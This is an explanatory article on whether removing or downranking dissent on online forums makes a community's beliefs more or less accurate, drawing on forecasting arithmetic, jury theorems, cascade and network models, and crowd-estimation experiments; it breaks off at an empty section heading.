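# How forum moderation affects the accuracy of what a community believes

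## What moderation changes and how a group's accuracy is measured

Forum moderation is any rule or action that determines who may post, what stays up and what readers can easily see. A forum may leave these decisions to paid administrators, volunteers, software or members' votes. Moderation also happens on research forums such as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, where people develop and argue over ideas about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Forums moderate dissent as well as spam and abuse. Dissent here means a contribution that disagrees with the view most members hold at the time, whether or not it is correct. When a forum removes dissent or makes it harder to find, do its members' beliefs become more or less accurate?

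Moderation could plausibly make a community's beliefs more accurate or less. Removing bad arguments saves readers' attention and may keep knowledgeable members who would otherwise leave, but removing disagreement may deprive the community of a correction it needed. Direct evidence is scarce because researchers who study moderation mostly measure other things. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews earlier field studies and lists effects on harmful behavior, participation, engagement and perceptions of fairness, none of which shows whether a community's beliefs are true. It concludes that no single action works uniformly across users, outcomes and contexts.

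### The tools

In *The Virtues of Moderation*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015) sorts moderation into four techniques: excluding people, pricing participation (in money or effort), organizing content and setting norms. The tools that most affect dissent are listed below, roughly from harshest to mildest.

- Banning shuts an author out, for a time or for good.
- Removing a post takes down one contribution and leaves its author free to write another.
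- Approval of newcomers holds back a new user's first contributions until a moderator accepts them.
- A rate limit caps how often a user may post or comment.
- Collapsing folds a comment into a single line that readers must click to open.
- Vote-based sorting puts contributions with a high net score, which many forums call karma, above the rest.
- Hiding scores keeps the votes out of sight, so that readers judge a comment before they learn what others thought of it.

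Bans, deletions and refusals to publish all count as removal, since the contribution is not there to read. Collapsing and sorting are downranking, which leaves the contribution up but makes it harder to find. In practice, downranking can have almost the same effect as removal. Grimmelmann calls filtering deletion's "non-destructive cousin" and remarks that the ten-thousandth search result might as well not exist. A comment at the bottom of a very long thread is not much easier to find. Rate limits fall between removal and downranking, because every post remains visible but a lone dissenter with ten critics can answer only one or two of them. Hiding scores leaves the discussion intact and guards against herding, the habit of moving one's own judgment or vote toward what others have already expressed.

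Moderators can use most of these tools openly or in secret. Under a "shadow ban", for instance, authors can see their own posts but nobody else can. Secrecy matters for accuracy because readers can't try to allow for a filter they don't know about.

### Three routes from moderation to belief

Moderation affects beliefs indirectly, by changing what readers see, who stays in the community and what people dare to say. A single rule can have good effects through one of these changes and bad effects through another.

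Readers of a moderated thread see an unrepresentative sample of the group's opinions. That sample is better than the whole if moderation filters out only errors, but if it filters out a point of view, readers underestimate how many informed people hold that view and never see the reasons for it. Filters also tend to remove more than intended. During the 2020 US election, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of Facebook users for three months. Princeton University (2023) puts the study population at 23,000. According to George Washington University's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), these users saw less material from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw much less political news overall, and their knowledge of the news fell. It is uncertain how far this result extends beyond the sample, and reshares differ from dissenting posts,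 but the experiment shows that removing a stream of content can leave people knowing less even when much of that content is bad.

Moderation can also change who belongs to a group. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which people join or leave a platform according to the share of its content that suits them. In that model, a rule that expels some users can produce a larger community than no rule would, because others stay who would have left. It can also widen the range of content. The model holds individual beliefs fixed, but changes in membership can still shift a group's measured average view without anyone changing their mind. Something like this happened on Reddit, a site made up of many separately moderated communities. New and largely right-wing users drove much of the rise in polarization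 there before the 2016 US election, according to the University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization*, which contrasts this with the theory that existing members had grown more extreme.

Moderation can also affect what members are willing to write. Someone who expects downvotes or a ban may keep a doubt private, which makes the doubt look rarer than it is. But *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a study of the opinions that Reddit users leave unspoken, hypothesizes that active moderation makes people with minority views more likely to voice them, because removing harassment reduces the fear of personal attack. It cites earlier work in which users were more willing to take part in a moderated political community than in an unmoderated one. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether moderators target insults or opinions.

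Authors can react only to moderation they notice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites an earlier study of Facebook comments. Authors became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed a comment and notified them, but the researchers found no significant effect when Facebook hid a comment without notice. Quiet downranking therefore seems to work mainly by changing what readers see. A visible negative score could also influence the author, who can see it too.

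### Calibration, the Brier score and collective belief

A group's collective belief is its view on a question, which researchers measure as an average, a median, a consensus statement or a survey result. These measures can give different results. Suppose five members estimate the chance of an event, and four say 80% while the fifth says 10%. The median is 80% and the average is 66%. If the forum bans the fifth member, the average rises to 80% and the median stays at 80%.

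Judging whether the ban helped requires knowing how the forecast events turned out. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated group says 70%, the event happens about seven times in ten. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

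Take ten questions on which six of the events happen. A forecast of 80% on each is off by 0.2 six times and by 0.8 four times:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = (0.24 + 2.56) / 10 = 0.28

A forecast of 60% on each is off by 0.4 six times and by 0.6 four times:

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = (0.96 + 1.44) / 10 = 0.24

Both forecasters leaned the right way on the same six questions, but the one who said 80% did worse than a person who answered 50% throughout, entirely because of overconfidence. When a forecaster gives the same probability *p* to every question and a share *q* of the events happen, the Brier score equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is 0.24 in this example, which is the lowest score a forecaster can get by repeating a single number. The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.04 for the 80% forecast and zero for the 60% forecast.

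A community that answers every question with the historical average may be well calibrated but of little use, because its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who could distinguish them, giving 90% to the six events that happened and 10% to the four that did not, would score 0.01.

The same arithmetic applies to the five forum members if each repeats their figure on all ten questions. With the dissenter included, the group's average of 66% scores about 0.244. After the ban, the average of 80% scores 0.28, so the ban made the group less accurate. Had nine of the ten events happened, the same ban would have improved the score from about 0.148 to 0.10. Whether the ban improves accuracy depends on which side was nearer the truth, and a moderator has to act before anyone knows that.

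Many of the questions that matter to members of research forums have no outcome to score beliefs against, or won't have one for decades. Researchers then have to use substitutes, such as quizzes with known answers, which may test beliefs quite different from the ones in dispute.

### Why dissent and low quality are hard to separate

Moderators usually say that they remove bad contributions rather than dissent, and often they are right. Grimmelmann distinguishes abuse, where the content itself does the harm, from manipulation, where someone handles worthwhile content in a way that harms the community. His example of manipulation is a moderator on a science site who deletes posts by climate scientists and leaves up those by climate change deniers. To apply this distinction, a moderator must already know which posts are worthwhile, and on an open research question that is often what is in dispute.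 Where the majority is right, most dissent is mistaken, and even an unbiased moderator would remove more of it.

Moderation can also be biased in ways that total removal rates hide. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes an experiment in which researchers let people censor comments. Participants who felt their identity was strongly tied to a political cause removed almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those that agreed with them. Participants with a weak attachment removed about 20% of each. If both kinds of comment were equally common, the two groups would remove 23% and 20% of comments overall, so their policies would look nearly the same. The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* reports that Huang and his collaborators documented political bias in the comment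 removals of more than a hundred Reddit communities.

Software has the same difficulty. Google's Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for "toxicity", defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The two sides often disagree about whether a comment is unreasonable. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that they dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly measured comment length, and several others because they too often flagged constructive posts.

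### Why comparing strict forums with lax ones misleads

Comparing the accuracy of members in strict and lax forums can't by itself show what moderation does, because different people choose each kind. A strict forum for epidemiologists will probably beat an open message board on questions about epidemics, even if its rules have no effect. Rules also vary with a forum's purpose. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which covers thousands of Reddit communities, found that discussion communities and those for specific identity groups were 1.36 times more likely to have rules restricting who can participate. Moderators may also tighten the rules in response to a run of bad posts, so strictness would go along with poor discussion without having caused it.

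Following one forum before and after a rule change removes some of these differences, but the result can depend on how long the researcher keeps measuring. In the same Reddit study, members' perceptions of how their community was run improved immediately after moderators added rules, but the improvement typically faded after about six months. A researcher who stopped at three months would have missed the decline and judged the change too favorably.

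### What an ideal test would need

A convincing test would assign the moderation rule at random, use questions with known answers, and measure beliefs before and after. Random assignment addresses the selection problem, known answers make accuracy measurable, and measuring beliefs beforehand shows whether people learned anything or already differed. Rules should be assigned to whole communities, because a rule applied to only a few scattered readers can hardly change who stays or what members dare to write. Researchers should also keep questioning people who leave. Otherwise, if the least accurate members were driven out, the remaining members would appear to have learned something.

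Existing experiments meet parts of this standard. Grüning and Katsaros ran two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, with 100,000 users in each. Filtering cut views of offensive comments by 12% in one trial and views of offensive posts by 95% in the other, with almost no change in how much people visited, read or wrote. The trials recorded behavior but not attitudes, so the effect on beliefs is unknown.

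In *The Effects of Peer-Controlled or Moderated Online Collaboration on Group Problem Solving*, Zhang and Peck (2003) measured whether groups answered correctly. They randomly assigned 35 groups of four or five statistics students to forums with or without moderators and gave them twelve problems, each with one most appropriate statistical technique. Groups with moderators gave significantly better reasoning (p = .032). They were also correct more often, but this difference was not significant (p = .096), and some groups in both conditions had already reached the maximum score. The study had no pretest. More importantly, its moderators were facilitators who encouraged participation, kept discussion on topic and prompted students with questions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of removing posts. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 Finnish citizens to deliberate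 face to face, online with human moderators or online with automated moderation, to compare opinion formation and learning.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues comes closest to the ideal. Over six months around the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to normal feeds or to one of five re-ranked versions. They tested participants at the start, just before the election and again before the inauguration. Each time, participants saw five recent political headlines, two of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and marked each as true, false or unsure. Re-ranking had no significant effect on this measure of news knowledge, even in the version that added stories from credible news outlets.

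A five-item quiz is a coarse measure, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. None of the five versions singled out dissent from a group's majority view. One moved insults and moral outrage lower in the feed, and another added posts that challenged political stereotypes. The experiment also changed the feeds of individuals scattered across very large platforms, and Stray and colleagues state that their design cannot estimate the effects of changing everyone's feed.

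## What theory predicts when disagreement is filtered

A researcher using a mathematical model can change the rules for a whole community at once and compare its beliefs with a truth fixed in advance, which none of the experiments above could do. But the result depends on assumptions about how people reason and talk. Most of the models below measure whether a group reaches the correct answer, while the models of self-censorship measure who speaks, which is only indirectly related to accuracy.

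### Mill's argument for hearing error

John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument against silencing dissent in *On Liberty* (1859), and it applies whether the dissenters are right or wrong. If a silenced opinion is true, the community loses a chance to correct itself. If it is partly true, which Mill thought the more common case, it may supply part of the truth that the majority view lacks. Even a wholly false opinion is worth hearing, because people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means.

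Mill's argument for hearing wholly false opinions concerns understanding more than accuracy. A member who believes a true claim for no good reason scores as well on a quiz as one who can defend it. But poor understanding may reduce accuracy later, since someone who doesn't know why a belief is true can hardly tell when new evidence undermines it.

### When a wrong estimate improves the average

Suppose five members estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 60, 80, 90, 120 and 150. The mean is 100. If a moderator removes the 150 as an outlier, the mean falls to 87.5, an error of 12.5. If the last estimate were 400 instead, the mean would start at 150, and removing the outlier would cut the error from 50 to 12.5.

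The member who said 150 was further from the truth than anyone else in the group, but that high estimate offset the others, which were too low on balance. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Dropping the 150 makes the remaining members more accurate on average, cutting the average squared error from 1,000 to 625. But the variance falls further, from 1,000 to about 469, so the squared error of the mean rises from 0 to about 156. With the other four estimates unchanged, a fifth anywhere between 87.5 and 212.5 would bring the mean closer to the truth, so a dissenter can be wrong by more than 100% and still improve the group's answer.

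The median, by contrast, falls from 90 to 85 whether the moderator removes the 150 or the 400. Keeping the 400 and taking the median leaves an error of 10, which is smaller than the error from removing it and taking the mean. A group worried about wild estimates can therefore let everyone submit one and take the median. This is of limited help on a discussion forum, where most contributions are arguments and have no median.

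### What silence tells a reader

Readers of a forum seldom average anything. They are more likely to notice whether anyone has objected. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone reviews it, and five reviewers examine it independently. Each objects with probability 0.3 if the claim is false and 0.05 if it is true. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, for a true claim and 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, for a false one. A reader who sees no objection should therefore believe the claim with probability

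0.774 / (0.774 + 0.168) ≈ 0.82

Now suppose moderators hide two thirds of all objections, without regard to whether they are sound. The chance that a given reviewer's objection appears falls to 0.1 for a false claim and about 0.017 for a true one. The same calculation gives

0.919 / (0.919 + 0.590) ≈ 0.61

Readers now see a filtered sample, which does not represent the group's opinions as a whole. A reader who is unaware of the filter will still give the claim an 82% probability when only 61% is warranted. That reader's Brier score on such claims is about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

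A reader who knows how much the moderators hide can correct for it, and should take any objection that gets through more seriously because others may be hidden. If exactly one objection is visible, the claim has a 36% chance of being true without the filter but only a 19% chance with it. But knowing about the filter does not recover the lost information. The filter raises the share of claims with no visible objection from about 47% to about 75%, so the absence of objections is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

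The result depends on the moderators' judgment. To hide every objection to a true claim and leave up every objection to a false one, they would already have to know which claims were true. If they did this, a reader who saw no objections to a claim would have reason to be about 86% confident in it, and filtering would have made readers better informed.

### Majorities whose members make the same mistakes

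The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet analyzed a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and that members' errors are independent. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, so under these assumptions a forum should never turn anyone away. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

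Independence is the hard assumption to satisfy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the shared evidence as an ideal interpreter would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reading, but even that reading is wrong when the evidence is misleading. The chance of a correct majority therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads 10% of the time and each juror matches the ideal reading 60% of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 88% of the time, and a larger jury can't do better than 90%.

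A dissenter who brings evidence the others have not seen can therefore raise the maximum accuracy a group can reach. One who only interprets the shared evidence differently can't, but may still help a small group get closer to that maximum. A moderation rule that filters out both will lose evidence when it excludes the first dissenter, but may not when it excludes the second.

A group whose members think independently can also be more accurate than a group of better-informed members who think alike. If five people err independently and each is right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 76% of the time. A thousand people who all copy a source that is right 70% of the time are still right only 70% of the time. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) review a stronger result that Ladha proved in 1992. When groups tend to make opposite mistakes, a majority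 can become more accurate even if some voters are poorly informed, much as the estimate of 150 offset the low estimates above.

Braha and de Aguiar also simulate voters who start with no reliable information and repeatedly consult one another and a few leaders whose views never change. Networks dominated by a few highly connected members produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks where people mostly consulted those near them. A forum that shows everyone the same top-rated comments probably resembles the first kind of network. But the model also gives a reason to doubt that disagreement helps a group when the person disagreeing knows nothing about the question. If voters have any lasting tendency to adopt the opposite of what they hear, the majority's accuracy falls toward that of a coin toss as the electorate grows.

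### Cascades of agreement

The jury theorem assumes that people vote at the same time, but on a forum they speak in turn and can see what others have concluded. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can stop a group of fully rational people from learning.

In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a belief. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way with probability *p*. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

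1. Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so her decision reveals what it was.
2. Bob adopts if Ann adopted and his evidence is also favorable. If his evidence is unfavorable, it exactly cancels hers, and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted. Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favorable and that Bob's probably was, which together outweigh any unfavorable evidence of her own. She adopts whatever her evidence shows.
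4. Carol's decision therefore tells Dan nothing new. He is in her position and adopts too, as does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade. It can start in either direction, and it can start by accident. Two favorable pieces of evidence followed by two unfavorable ones lead everyone to adopt, and the same four in reverse order lead everyone to reject. The chance that the group settles on the right answer is

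*p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

If *p* is 0.7, this comes to about 75%. Someone who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so all the later members add only five percentage points. If people could see one another's evidence as well as their decisions, the group would become almost certain to reach the truth.

In a forum, votes and statements of agreement are like decisions, while comments that give reasons are closer to evidence. If a forum collapses objections but leaves scores visible, readers see more of what others decided and less of what might have changed their minds.

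Cascades are also fragile. Because they rest on little evidence, one new piece of public evidence can break them, even if it is no better than what each member already has in private. A single visible objection might be enough, so removing even a short one can do a lot of harm. A mistaken objection can also break a correct cascade, but the group has a good chance of recovering if members can see each other's reasons.

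In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues discuss how a stubborn member can help. Suppose Bob slightly overrates his own evidence, and everyone but Bob knows it. He now follows his evidence where he would have tossed a coin, so Carol learns exactly what it was. This helps everyone who chooses after Bob, though not Bob himself. For *p* = 0.7, his overconfidence raises the chance of a correct outcome from about 75% to about 81%.

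If others know that the first speaker, Ann, has slightly more reliable evidence than they do, Bob defers to her immediately, and the whole group ends up relying on one person. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones. Hiding scores for a time could similarly help readers judge for themselves.

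Cascades depend on people having few ways to express themselves. A choice between adopting and rejecting hides much of what people think, including slight doubts that they would reveal if they could state any probability. In one version of the model, with *p* at 0.7, increasing the number of options from three to five cut the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2, on a scale where the truth is either 0 or 1. More options do not always help, because people can settle on a noncommittal middle option. The group also escapes permanent error if a member may occasionally have evidence strong enough to overturn any consensus, but banning such a member would remove that protection.

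### Slower agreement in Zollman's networks

In cascade models, groups go wrong because people see others' decisions without the evidence behind them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that sharing the evidence too widely can also mislead a group in some circumstances. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his simulations and tests how far the result extends.

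Imagine doctors choosing between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse, and each starts with a random level of confidence that it is better. In every round, each doctor treats a batch of patients with whichever drug they think is better. The doctors then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

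Evidence about the new drug comes only from doctors who prescribe it, so if every doctor loses confidence in it, the evidence stops and the mistake becomes permanent. This can easily happen because the difference between the drugs is tiny. Out of 1,000 patients, the new drug should cure just one more than the old drug, and about 46% of the time it would cure fewer than the 500 expected with the old drug. If every doctor hears every result, one run of bad luck can put them all off together. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and hear only from their neighbors, some are likely to keep testing the new drug long enough to discover that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

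Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with success rates for the better option from 50.1% to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials and groups of 4 to 100 members. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times. Having fewer connections helped only in a small part of this range, where the options were almost equal and both batches and groups were small. Elsewhere it slowed learning and brought no benefit. They conclude that the effect could happen in a real community, but that more evidence is needed before anyone uses it as advice.

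Zollman's result is a reason to keep dissenters testing an unpopular option, at least for a while, rather than to remove them. A sparse network slows the spread of favorable and unfavorable results alike, while moderation aimed at dissent suppresses one side. If the dissenters are the last people still testing the option, banning them produces the permanent error that the sparse network prevents.

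More models support the value of temporary disagreement than the value of sparse networks. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubborn individuals, noisy communication and sparse networks can all improve a group's eventual solution by maintaining a range of solutions before the group agrees. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the same mechanisms can also do harm by keeping a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

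Disagreement may also help people notice what is wrong with the theory they have. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that an accepted theory's failures often become visible only when it is compared with a rival. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated this with scientists who began undecided between two 18th-century theories of burning. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and the other that it takes up oxygen. Half of the scientists measured the gas absorbed, which fits both theories, and half measured the change in mass, which favors oxygen. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favor phlogiston and the mass group oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen. This suggests that a forum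 should let members state which view they hold as well as report findings. However, the simulated scientists already had the better theory among their options, and a real community may first need a dissenter to propose it.

### When people censor themselves

All these models assume that people act on what they think or pass on what they know. The economist Glenn Loury explained in a 1994 essay on self-censorship why they might not, even without a moderator. Listeners judge speakers as well as arguments, so if people hostile to a community's values often express a certain doubt, members will suspect anyone who expresses it. Loyal members who share the doubt will then keep quiet to avoid suspicion.

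When loyal members keep quiet about a doubt, the suspicion that people who voice it are hostile becomes more accurate. Suppose 30 loyal members and 10 hostile ones have the same doubt. If all 40 voice it, a quarter of them are hostile. If 20 of the loyal members fall silent, the share rises to half, and the other 10 loyal members have more reason to stop. Once they do, everyone who voices the doubt is hostile, and listeners who assume so are right, even though the doubt itself may be sound.

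The economist Stephen Morris formally modeled a related argument in 2001. In his model, an adviser has useful information and wants the same outcome as the person she advises, but that person suspects she may be biased toward one option. If her information favors that option, an honest report will make her look biased and weaken her future advice, so she may recommend the opposite. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. In a repeated version of the model, she cares about her reputation only because she wants to keep being useful.

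Both arguments need an audience that draws conclusions about speakers from their opinions. Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, analyze a simpler pressure, in which people enjoy agreement and dislike disagreement. Speakers gain one point when a contact voices the same view, lose one when a contact voices the opposite view, and lose *c* points each time they speak. Both camps keep speaking only if more than (1 + *c*)/2 of each member's contacts share that member's view. When *c* is 0.2, that threshold is 60%. A minority scattered evenly through a forum can't exceed it, but one with its own section of the forum might.

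Under this model, any rule that makes speaking harder or riskier raises the threshold, and a rule that protects speakers from abuse could lower it. A camp that has fallen silent may stay silent even after the original conditions return, because nobody wants to be the first to speak. Castillo and Cozzo hold private opinions fixed, so their model predicts what a community will hear but not what it will believe.

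*Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models the extreme case in which everyone privately knows the truth. Each simulated person faces pressure to agree with others and discomfort at departing from the truth, and changes what they say only if neither gets worse. Once everyone publicly agrees on a falsehood, nobody changes their statement, because the first to do so would face more pressure. Luo and colleagues prove that if nobody states the truth at the start, no pattern of connections between people guarantees that they will eventually agree on it. The first dissenter is therefore unusually valuable in this model, but on most open research questions nobody privately knows the answer, and the first dissenter may be wrong.

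### The case for filtering

The models so far mostly ignore the time it takes to read. A reader might have time for only 10 comments in a thread of 100. If 20 of the 100 are informative, 10 chosen at random will include about two informative ones. Suppose moderators remove 60 of the 80 uninformative comments and, by mistake, five of the informative ones. Ten comments chosen at random from the remaining 35 will include about four informative ones. The typical reader learns more, even though the forum has lost a quarter of its informative comments. Whether the community gains depends on which comments it lost. Losing five restatements of a familiar point would hardly matter, but one of the five may have been the only statement of a serious objection.

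Bad comments can also drive away people whose comments are good. In the model by Dwork and colleagues, someone who dislikes a bad comment as much as they enjoy a good one will leave an unfiltered forum when fewer than half of the comments are acceptable to them. If they dislike it three times as much, they will leave when the share drops below three quarters. Each departure changes the mix for those who remain and can set off others, until almost nobody is left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, cited this kind of decline to defend strict moderation there. The model contains no measure of knowledge, so it supports a claim about accuracy only if the people who would leave are better informed than those whom moderators remove.

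The jury theorem no longer predicts that larger groups are more accurate when newcomers are much less competent than existing members. Three independent members who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Adding two who do no better than chance lowers this to about 82%. A forum could therefore become more accurate by excluding people who guess, if it could identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that any proxy for competence may be misleading. Treating disagreement with the majority as a sign of incompetence is especially risky, because the members who remain will tend to share the majority's mistakes.

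Moderators also have good reason to filter repetition. Suppose one report doubles the odds that a claim is true, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 67%. If five people post the same report and the reader mistakes them for independent sources, the odds double five times and confidence rises to 97%. Removing or merging the duplicates would correct this error without removing any evidence. Majorities can repeat themselves too, so a rule against repetition need not mainly affect dissenters.

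Going along with others is sometimes reasonable. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) acknowledges an argument that conforming can improve a group's beliefs because it is a rough way of pooling independent data. This works best when the people being followed have formed their views separately. If they are also following others, as in a cascade, there is little independent data to pool.

### When each prediction holds

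The predictions conflict less than they seem to, since they apply to different circumstances.

| Prediction | Holds when | Weakens or reverses when |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an outlying estimate makes the average worse | The outlier errs in the opposite direction from the other members, and not too far | The outlier is extreme, or errs in the same direction as the others |
| Hiding objections makes readers overconfident | Readers take silence at face value, and moderators hide sound objections along with unsound ones | Readers know how much is missing, or moderators reliably hide only mistaken objections |
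| A larger majority is more accurate | Members do better than chance and err independently | Shared evidence misleads them, or newcomers are much less competent |
| Early agreement traps a group in error | People see verdicts without reasons and have few ways to express doubt | Reasons are visible, or some members may have decisive evidence |
| Slower agreement helps a group find the truth | The options are nearly equal, data are scarce and researchers are few | Data are plentiful, or delay is costly |
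| Members hide sound doubts | Audiences judge speakers by their opinions, or speaking costs more than support from others makes up for | Speakers can remain anonymous, or have enough like-minded contacts |
| Filtering makes a community more accurate | Attention is scarce, and moderators can recognize poor contributions without relying on whether they agree with them | Moderators use disagreement as a sign of poor quality, or remove the only source of some evidence |

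## Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

The models above do not show how strongly real people respond to what they see. In the experiments below, people answered questions with known answers, such as the number of dots in an image, and most of them saw what others had answered. They could not talk, give reasons or find out who the others were. Each experiment mainly measured accuracy, usually as the distance between the truth and the group's mean or median. None of the researchers set out to study moderation, but several changed which answers people could see, as a forum does when it sorts or hides comments.

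### Threads that showed only the highest guesses

*The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads* (Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard, 2020) reports the closest laboratory analogue of a ranking filter. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 6,196 people made 11,748 guesses at the number of dots in an image. The four images had 55, 148, 403 and 1,097 dots. Participants had a minute to answer, saw each image at most once, and earned a $1 bonus for a guess within 10% of the true number.

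People joined each thread one after another, as commenters do. In twelve threads, they saw the one, three or nine most recent guesses. In another twelve, they saw the one, three or nine highest guesses made so far in the thread. Four control threads showed no guesses. The threads showing recent guesses produced 5,990 answers, those showing the highest guesses produced 3,934, and the controls produced 1,824.

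People who saw no guesses did well on the smallest image, but on the harder ones their median fell below the truth. Seeing recent guesses helped correct this, but only when the image was hard and many guesses were visible. When nine were visible, the thread's median was statistically indistinguishable from the truth on all four images.

In the filtered threads where participants saw the three or nine highest guesses, the median was instead well above the truth, and the error grew with the number of dots. A few absurd answers could not have caused this, because a median is too high only if at least half the answers are. Showing only the highest guess had little effect, and the median still tended to be slightly low. Perhaps people found it easy to dismiss one wild number (the software accepted anything up to 1,000,000), while nine high numbers looked like agreement.

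Sensible guesses also can't correct a display of the highest guesses. A new guess appears only if it exceeds one already shown, so the displayed numbers never fall. By contrast, in a thread that shows the nine latest guesses, an absurd one disappears after nine more people answer.

The experiment ran only one thread for each of its 28 combinations of image and display. A typical thread had hundreds of participants, but they influenced one another, so an unlucky early guess could have affected everyone who came later. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single thread.

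### How much people followed what they saw

Researchers often measure social influence by asking people for an estimate, showing them what others said, and asking again. But people also change their answers when they have learned nothing new. Engelhardt and colleagues instead asked each person only once per image and inferred influence from the pattern of guesses across a thread.

Their statistical model assumes that a thread contains between two and five types of participant. People of one type might raise or lower their guesses along with the visible ones, while people of another type ignore them. The model estimates how likely each participant is to belong to each type. The participant's "persuadability score" is the average of the types' responsiveness, weighted by these probabilities. For example, a participant with a 75% chance of belonging to a type with a responsiveness of 0.8, and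 a 25% chance of belonging to a type with a responsiveness of 0, scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the visible guesses made little or no difference, about 0.4 suggests a compromise, and anything above 0.6 indicates strong influence.

The researchers acknowledge that the score can make someone look persuadable when their guess matches the visible ones, even if they would have guessed the same alone.

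Persuadability rose with the number of dots and with the number of visible guesses. On the hardest image with nine recent guesses, most people's persuadability was around 0.5. In the filtered threads, participants increasingly split into those who followed the high guesses closely and those who disregarded them. Under the strongest filtering, the close followers were a minority, but the median still rose because many others moved part of the way toward the high guesses.

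### Agreement without better averages

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) reached a less favorable conclusion about unfiltered estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for each answer close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

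When students could see one another's answers, their answers became much more alike, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, the researchers sorted each group's 12 answers and gave the group 6 points if the truth lay between the middle two, fewer points if it lay further out, and none if it lay outside the range. Seeing others' answers lowered a group's score by about one point. Yet students who saw them gained more confidence in their own estimates than students who didn't.

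An outsider who consulted such a group would find close agreement and might take it for strong evidence. But the students' own estimates had become more accurate on average. Under the previous section's formula for a group's squared error, if the variance of the estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must also fall. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis of the same data that confirmed this. Some of the students' extra confidence may therefore have been justified. Whether social information did harm depends partly on whether one cares about the group's average or each member's final belief, and for a forum's readers the latter may matter more.

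### When one person is at the center

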